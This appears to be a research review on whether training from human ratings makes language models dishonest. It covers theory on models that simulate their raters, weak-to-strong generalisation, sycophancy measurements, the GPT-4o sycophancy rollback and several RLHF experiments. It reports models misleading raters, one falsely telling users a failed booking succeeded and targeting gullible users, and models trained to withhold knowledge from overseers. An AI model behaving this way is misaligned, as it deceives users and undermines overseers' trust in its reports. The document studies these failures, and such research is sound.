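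Friedl and colleagues' first result on dishonesty concerns learnable mistakes, which an evaluator makes when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random slips don't count as long as the correct verdict remains the most likely one. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise, so it scores highest by giving the verdict it predicts. The researchers call an agent robustly capable if it always follows the highest-scoring policy, even when conditions change. In the settings they consider, such an agent must also have an accurate picture of the world. When the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, the agent therefore knows the truth but gives a different answer, so every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

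This proof makes precise the original argument's modest conclusion that honesty is not the highest-scoring policy when raters make predictable mistakes. It doesn't establish that training will move an honest model away from honesty, because it assumes an agent that already maximises reward, with no KL penalty and no limit on training. It also assumes that the evaluator's verdict doesn't depend on anything the agent says, so it doesn't cover raters whom a good explanation would persuade. Friedl and colleagues call the dishonest agent an evaluation simulator, but an agent that was honest apart from a complete list of exceptions would earn the same reward in training.

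The impossibility theorem applies to evaluators who make no errors in training but would make them elsewhere. In one example, an engineer correctly labels code as working or broken, and the agent later encounters code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Predicting the correct labels and predicting the engineer's labels work equally well in training and give different answers only on the new code. A training strategy that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others may therefore produce an agent that does either.

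The theorem establishes only what may happen and gives no probability for either outcome. It does not apply to a strategy that reliably prefers honest agents, for instance by examining their internal calculations. It also assumes that the agent and developers share the same set of variables, which removes the difficulty of translating between different concepts.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding truth then rewards honesty, and this often holds for less capable agents too. For example, if an infallible video review checks every call after the match, the referee who trusts his linesmen does best by saying what he thinks is most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Developers could use such rewards where answers can be checked without relying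 on opinion, but the agent could still behave differently on questions outside its training.

### Whether models copy their supervisors

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test whether a capable model learns its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a strong pretrained model only on the predictions of a weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. It did not merely imitate the weaker model's labels, although it was trained only to match them.

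This is evidence against the strongest version of the human simulator prediction, in which any error in the labels makes a model copy its supervisor. ARC's comparison concerns models that fit their training data as well as possible, and a model in actual training may not fit its data that closely. In some later explanations of the result, the student fits its data imperfectly because it stops training before it has learned the teacher's errors, or because a penalty keeps it from fitting them. A strong KL penalty could protect an honest model in a similar way.

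Other theoretical work relates the student's improvement to how often it departs from its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of a bound that Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures the disagreement between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a residual that weakens the guarantee. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.10. A student that simulates the teacher perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the bound guarantees no improvement. A large misfit doesn't prove that the student is more accurate than the teacher, since a student that departed from its teacher at random would have a large misfit and a large ε.

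*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which the strong model outperforms the weak model because it cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. If so, the strong model's advantage depends on how hard those mistakes are to fit. Human misconceptions have short descriptions and appear throughout a language model's training text, so they should be easier to fit than the errors of a small classifier, which the model has never encountered. A capable model might not learn a weak model's errors but still learn to repeat a myth that most of its raters believe.

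A strong model has good reason to depart from its labels only when it knows the answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that researchers trying to improve weak supervision should establish whether it does. The paper also describes a 2023 method that adds a term to the training loss to reinforce the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. For an already honest model, such a term would directly counteract rater error, but it would also make the model keep its own mistakes where the raters were right.

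Weak-to-strong experiments usually measure accuracy, so they cannot show whether a student that repeats its teacher's mistake still encodes the right answer. To study that, researchers build models whose outputs do not reflect all of their knowledge. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" language models (2024) are an early example, and Friedl and colleagues cite them as a way to stress-test methods for extracting hidden knowledge.

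In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) argues that existing model organisms fall short. He trained new ones to find security weaknesses in code, but to withhold a solution when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer and cooperate when they think the overseer does. He also trained them to resist attempts to extract the answer while keeping their knowledge advantage, and his strongest model resisted much better than earlier ones. These models show that a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks the overseer knows. Because Finke trained this behavior deliberately, we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary rater mistakes would have the same effect.

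### Telling a simulator from a mistaken model

A model that says the diamond is safe when a robber has taken it may simply be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues say that a model knew better if it understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and correctly predicted the observable consequences of the event it denied. In the clearest cases, some feature of its internal calculations tracks the truth and helps it make those predictions. They consider these conditions strong evidence of knowledge but don't claim that anyone can yet test for them in an arbitrary model.

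Researchers could test the Great Wall claim the same way, by asking the model to choose a camera for a lunar base that has to photograph the wall. If it specifies a powerful telescope but tells raters that the wall is visible to the naked eye, it still uses the correct information in its work. If it makes the same mistake in both tasks, training may have changed what it believes, or it may never have known. The model could also be simulating its judge in both tasks, so the camera question is more informative if the model has no reason to expect a rater to score its answer.

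Researchers could also change what the judge can see. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical break-ins, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A simulator would report only the obvious tampering, but so would an honest model that noticed tampering only from clues visible to people. Researchers would therefore also need evidence that the model had detected the hidden tampering. If developers trained the model on such comparisons, a simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent across them.

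Another option is to vary who asks the question and judges the answer. If a model tells a layperson that the Great Wall of China is visible from space but tells an astronaut that it isn't, ignorance alone doesn't explain its answers. This test would miss a model that always simulates the same typical rater, and a sycophantic model could give the same answers without simulating anyone in detail.

To distinguish a simulator from an honest model with a few exceptions, researchers would need to test subjects that the ratings never covered. The honest model should still report its beliefs there, while a simulator should repeat common human mistakes. Questions that nobody can answer yet, such as the result of an experiment that scientists have not run, would be especially useful. If a model's direct answers were no more accurate than human forecasts, but its plans for the same experiment reflected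 a more accurate prediction, the model would be omitting something it had worked out.

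## Sycophancy: predictions and observations

A sycophantic model changes its answer to a question depending on what the person asking seems to believe or want to hear. This makes sycophancy easier to detect than the simulation of a human judge, because researchers can add an opinion to a question and see whether the answer changes.

### What counts as sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier definitions. Cotra (2021) described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term, or follow the letter of your instructions, regardless of the long-term consequences. A popular later definition, from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), is giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In the thought experiment, a sycophantic model matches the views or wishes of the person it addresses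 at the expense of what it has reason to think true, and this last condition settles most of the hard cases.

Politeness alone isn't sycophancy, since a model can correct someone warmly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also excludes warmth, empathy and genuine agreement unless they displace the model's independent judgement or prevent a correction the user needed. Its definition doesn't require a factual error, so a model that praised a weak business plan could be sycophantic without saying anything verifiably false.

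A user's claim can also be evidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a 90% chance and answer B 10%, and the user then says the answer is B. If such users are three times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true, the odds on A fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The model should become less confident but still answer A. If it had started at 60% for A, the same claim would raise B to 67%, and switching to B would be honest. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much factual sycophancy is a failure of this generally useful updating. They found that models also revise their answers in response to other sources, and defer to users even when no approval is at stake. On this account, the model gives the user's claim too much weight, and training it to ignore users could also make it worse at learning from them.

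Giving way to a good argument is honest if the argument changed the model's view. A clever but mistaken argument might lead an honest model to a false answer, which would make it less truthful but no less honest. To check whether the argument mattered, researchers can replace it with a bare "I don't think that's right". If the model still drops its answer, it was probably not responding to the reasons in the argument.

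Sycophancy is harder to identify when users describe their feelings. If someone writes that a friend's remark hurt them, the model has no reason to doubt it, and acknowledging the hurt isn't sycophantic. Declaring the friend wrong after hearing only one side may be. A model can also flatter a user by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you".

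Many tests count all agreement or validation as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces an automated grader that first assesses the user's claim, then flags the model's answer only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

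Agreeing with a false claim is evidence of dishonesty only if the model recognized that the claim was false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts such agreement as sycophantic only when the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question.

### The user and the rater

The four-premise argument predicts that a model will defer to its raters, who may not be the people it is talking to. Suppose most raters believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and a user correctly says that it isn't. A model that had learned to please the raters would contradict the user, while a sycophantic model would agree with the user. A test that varied only the user's opinion would not detect deference to raters, because the model would repeat the myth whatever the user said.

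The two kinds of deference coincide when users rate the answers to their own questions, or when independent raters like a model to agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia showed that even then, agreement generally increases only if agreeing answers earn more reward than corrections.

Sharma and colleagues examined whether raters rewarded sycophancy in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being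 equal, raters also preferred truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this dataset with two others in which the raters had different roles. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

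| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so it was deserved. A model could still learn from these cases that agreement is rewarded in general. In Chatbot Arena, where the raters are real users, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims, as one would expect if people dislike hearing that they behaved badly. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the raters' role may not fully explain the difference in their results.

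If ratings reward agreement with users, preference training should make models more sycophantic. The increase should be greatest on questions where the model is better informed than the user, and it should grow as developers optimise harder for high ratings.

### Early tests of base models

The early evidence gave the first prediction little support. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models questions from imaginary users who described themselves, made their opinion on politics, philosophy or language research clear, and asked the model to choose between two answers. Larger models sided with the user more often, but models without RLHF were about as sycophantic as those with it, and 1,000 steps of RLHF changed the rate by less than 5%. Perez and colleagues thought this might be because internet text contains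 many conversations between people who share views.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this surprising, because a base model has learned only to predict text and has no obvious reason to expect that an unfamiliar assistant will agree with the user. In 2023 nostalgebraist gave the language-research questions to OpenAI's models. The base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and larger ones were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two later models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed more than 90% of the time in an earlier run of the same test.

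Readers looked for an explanation. One pointed out that the prompts differed slightly from Anthropic's, but correcting this barely changed the results. Another suspected that Anthropic's models with no RLHF had received some other assistant training, but Perez denied this. Base models may simply differ because they learned from different text, since people agree much more on some websites than on others.

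*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also cites Wei and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters. Training those models to follow instructions increased it.

In a later online discussion, a commenter withdrew their claim that reinforcement learning causes sycophancy after another participant pointed to these studies. The commenter conceded that even calling it the main cause was wrong, because base models seemed more sycophantic than they had thought. They then thought that training after the base stage increases some kinds of sycophancy in some models, but has a small or negative effect on other kinds or in other models.

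### Before and after preference training

Newer studies measure the same model at several stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage. The base models went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and then preference training with DPO or a related method. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on checks of the answer instead of ratings.

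Yang and colleagues used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, including emotional validation and reluctance to give direct guidance. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers.

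| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
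| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average increase was about 0.3 points. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests and SmolLM3 on none. SycEval comes closest to measuring honesty because it counts only answers that were correct at first. On that test, preference training made two of the three models less sycophantic.

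Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly different training examples activated it. SFT examples scored about as high as preference data overall, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. But in all three models' preference data, the answers that training favoured scored higher on average than the rejected ones. By this measure, preference training pushed towards sycophancy even where the tests showed no increase, although high activation doesn't prove that an example makes a model more sycophantic.

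The SFT results may also hide an earlier effect of preference training. Other companies' models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had already been through preference training, so an open model could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues say they can't measure this influence because the companies don't publish their training recipes in enough detail.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the effect to preference training. In their tests of OLMo 3, sycophancy emerged at the DPO stage. When they trained the earlier checkpoint only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. Six methods that also used the rejected answers raised it at least as much as the original DPO. They conclude that the model learned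 from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and that the preferred answers did not need to be openly sycophantic. So preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if nobody rewarded agreement with a false claim.

Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. In one, the user includes a claim such as "I think the answer is B" with the question. In the other, the user objects after the model has answered. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the two behaviours had different origins.

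Every base model was influenced by a claim that came with the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved each model's ranking of sources. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the apparent deference may only be a response to seeing the letter.

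When the user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer, while every later checkpoint gave way more often. Preference training was not always the cause, since Tülu 3 gave way most after SFT and less after DPO. OLMo 2, however, gave way more with each successive stage.

### If the model is already sycophantic

Most of these experiments start preference training from a model that is already sycophantic, while the thought experiment starts from an honest one. The same ratings can reduce sycophancy in the first model and increase it in the second. Suppose users state false beliefs on 1,000 questions, and raters prefer the correction on 900 and the agreeing answer on 100. If training is strong enough that a model almost always gives the preferred answer, one that initially agreed half the time would go from 500 false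 answers to about 100, and an honest one would go from almost none to about 100.

A fall in sycophancy therefore doesn't show that the ratings are safe for an honest model. A clearer test would be to measure sycophancy separately on the questions where raters preferred the false answer. If a model learned to correct users even on those questions, that would be evidence against the argument.

A model that is already sycophantic has less room to become more so. SmolLM3 sided with the user on 91.8% of opinion questions before preference training, so that rate could have risen by at most 8.2 percentage points. The KL penalty can also preserve sycophancy, because it keeps the model close to a reference model that is itself sycophantic.

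Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training had probably contributed. They also argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, but preference training didn't remove it.

### When the model knows better

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and showed that they sometimes abandon answers they know. In one task, the assistants discussed famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. All five could identify the right poet when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake without correcting it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong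 answer, and GPT-4 was the least affected.

These results show that knowing the answer doesn't prevent sycophancy, but the prediction is that sycophancy should increase most where the model knows better. Yao and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they measured how firmly a model held each correct answer. They call a model's preference for its own answer over the user's the gap, and the amount by which the user's claim reduces it the push:

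gap = ln[P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)]

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the gap was ln 9, or about 2.2, and the push was ln 3, or about 1.1, so the model kept its answer. At 60% confidence, the gap was only 0.4, and the same push changed its answer.

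When the user's opinion came with the question, models mostly kept the answers they held firmly. This can make post-training look more protective against sycophancy than it is. Post-training made the typical gap between a model's first and second choices 2 to 20 times as large, so a model could change fewer answers while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

Firmly held answers were much less protected when the user said "I think the answer is B" after the model had already answered. OLMo 2 changed all of the 20% of answers it held most firmly, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of theirs. The released Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter. A user's unsupported opinion is poor evidence against an answer the model is almost sure of, so many of these changes look like compliance. But OLMo 2 behaved this way even before preference training. The main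 tests also used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and read a single answer letter, so models that reason before answering might behave differently.

The prediction also depends on where raters reward false answers. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with them, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts for each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored them below corrections that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up.

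Sharma and colleagues defined a hard misconception as one that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The reward for agreeing was therefore strongest where the model was least sure the user was wrong. This limits the damage to honesty, because a model without a firm belief has little to misreport. The protection would weaken if models learned to recognise misconceptions that still fooled their raters.

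### Stronger optimisation

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether optimising harder against the reward model made answers more sycophantic. They sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then chose the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers became less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a false attribution of a poem.

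But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat false attributions, and its feedback depended more on whether users said they liked the text. The same reward model therefore reduced one form of sycophancy under best-of-N and increased it under reinforcement learning. The starting models and prompts differed, so the strength of optimisation alone can't explain the results.

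In another test, a reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the selector always preferred the truth. Selection reduced sycophancy, but the reward model's mistakes kept it far higher than necessary.

OLMo 3's results are a reason not to attribute every increase in sycophancy to ratings. The model's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 percentage points, came during the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues do not establish why that stage made the model more agreeable.

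### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

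The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers in their own conversations. OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

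This is the case where deference to the rater becomes deference to the user. The result fits the prediction, but OpenAI did not report a controlled experiment that trained the same model with and without the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the model because users who tried the update liked it. User approval was part of both the training signal and the checks, so the checks were poorly suited to revealing that users were rewarding the wrong thing.

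### How users rate sycophantic advice

Cheng and colleagues measured these reactions directly in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where an online community had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model about a conflict from their own lives.

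Across the experiments, participants rated the supportive replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also said they were more likely to use the model again. The harm came from the replies' support for their actions. When one experiment varied warmth separately from content, warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

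Training on ratings like these would reward sycophantic advice. The evidence is less direct for factual questions, because the standard for a wrong judgement was a community's opinion about a personal conflict. Each participant also rated only one kind of reply, and people who saw both side by side might rate them differently.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The average difference was 48 points, so the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

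On posts where the online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time, against 0% for the community. In a set of harmful or irresponsible actions, they endorsed 47%. Averaging these two figures with the 48-point gap for general advice gives about 49. As a relative increase, the gap for general advice would be about 123%, but no relative increase can be calculated for the community posts because the human rate was zero.

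### More recent measurements

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported a test of 14 models that counted only inappropriate agreement. Their 3,298 prompts came from imaginary users with detailed personal histories, and included factual claims, moral judgements and opinions about the user's own work. Placing the user's profile directly before the prompt increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a user also increased it, even when that user had a different profile. A long passage of unrelated analysis slightly reduced it. Models can therefore become more sycophantic when given information about a user, without further training.

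## Experiments that change the ratings

If mistaken ratings cause honesty erosion, a model trained on better ratings should stay more honest. The closest tests train the same model with a flawed reward and with a correct one. Most of these experiments measure whether answers are true or convincing, not whether the model believes them, so their evidence about honesty is indirect.

### Time-limited raters

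Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks that are hard to check quickly. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. The researchers could check the answers without relying on the raters, because people working without a time limit had already settled the reading questions and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

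The rewards used in training imitated human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests each. The two-test rule's correlation with individual raters was 0.59, almost as high as the raters' correlation with each other (0.63).

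People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, the 10 programming students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The models' correctness barely changed, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
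|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. In the first reading condition, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

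Raters took at least as much care with programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the answers had become harder to judge. Arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and invented evidence looked more relevant. Wrong programs were less readable but often passed every test that a rater wrote.

### What the perfect reward isolates

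In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed all the tests. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less than in the first experiment. The starting model and the training method were the same, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the first experiment's larger increases, and the imperfect reward must have contributed.

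But on the reading task, the control made the reward accurate and also removed the model's incentive to argue well, because the perfect reward depended only on which answer the model chose. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. A reward for answers that were both true and persuasive might also have made the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

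The control also doesn't separate raters' mistakes from errors in the rewards used in their place. The programming reward was a fixed rule, and one of the reading rewards came from people who judged without a time limit. To isolate rater error, researchers could train copies of a model on ratings that differ only in how often the raters were wrong, and check whether more mistakes lead to more false answers.

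The results also don't show that the models said things they believed were false. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe. The same method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. The probe may have missed a signal, or the model may not have recognised its programs as wrong, in which case the programs were misleading but the model was not dishonest. The reading model also invented evidence before RLHF, so it was far from the already honest model of the thought experiment.

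Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may largely explain a significant part of the results. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic, but the commenter finds this defence unconvincing.

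The critics accept the underlying theory. In a forum version of their critique, they write that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people and that this has happened in real products. They object to this experiment as evidence for the theory. One failed replication doesn't refute all three results in the table, but it is a reason not to rely on the size of the effects.

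### When a few users reward falsehoods

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, also co-led an experiment that starts from a better-behaved model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Before the experiment, its behavior was almost entirely appropriate, except for some of its advice on risky choices. The researchers then trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

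In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking for a user and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it poorly when it mentioned the error, and after training it often told them that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to support harmful choices and extreme political opinions when users rewarded this. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

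The booking result is closer to honesty erosion than anything in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The error message appeared in the model's conversation, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the false report. As in Lang and colleagues' example of hidden installation failures, the users mistakenly trusted a report they could not check.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed a setting where users discussed personal problems, so that only some of them rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

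The other 98% gave sound ratings, but only for their own conversations. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with each of the 2 susceptible users in 100 and loses one point with each of the other 98. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 96 points, while one that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain 2. The majority's ratings therefore penalise encouraging everyone but don't reduce the reward for encouraging only the susceptible users.

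The majority of users would protect the susceptible minority if the model couldn't tell them apart. In this example, a model that recognised both susceptible users but mistook three others for susceptible ones would lose a point overall, and would do better by treating everyone properly. In the experiment, notes described some users as gullible and others as independent, which made them easy to tell apart. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, similar behaviour appeared with arbitrary traits, with subtle differences in the opening message, and even when only a second exchange revealed the difference. The model had a little more trouble telling users apart in some of these tests.

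A minority has less influence when the raters are independent. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It therefore can't tailor the answer to that person, but it can still learn the mistakes that most raters share.

The researchers mixed in general safety data with sound ratings, up to 75% of the training material, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The added examples rewarded good behaviour in other conversations and left the reward for bad behaviour in place. They improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but even without them, a model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on these tests than before training.

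The experiment shows that a model can learn such a narrow exception, but not how often it would learn one from real ratings. The researchers wrote the scenarios and instructed the simulated users to respond in ways that rewarded bad behaviour. They consider it plausible that at least some real users respond this way, but they didn't measure how many.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Another way to remove raters' mistakes from the reward is to remove the raters. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004 for surveys whose correct answers nobody knows. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

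score = ln(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) − KL(actual shares ‖ your prediction)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the whole group's predictions. The last term takes points away from respondents whose predictions were inaccurate.

Suppose a user says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and a model answers ten times. It disagrees with the user in six answers and agrees in four. Each time, it also predicts that the ten answers will split evenly. Disagreement is more common than predicted, so each disagreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, minus 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction. Each agreeing answer scores ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22, minus the same 0.02. Training on these scores would therefore make the model less likely to agree with the user.

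The scores depend on the predictions as well as the answers, but not on any facts about the Great Wall. If all ten had predicted only 30% agreement, agreeing answers would have been more common than predicted and would have scored about 0.27, while the honest answers would have scored about −0.18.

The rule favours honesty because people's own opinions influence what they expect of others. People who think the wall isn't visible usually expect that answer to be more common than people who disagree do. They therefore think the rest of the group will probably underestimate how common it is, so they can expect a good score for giving it.

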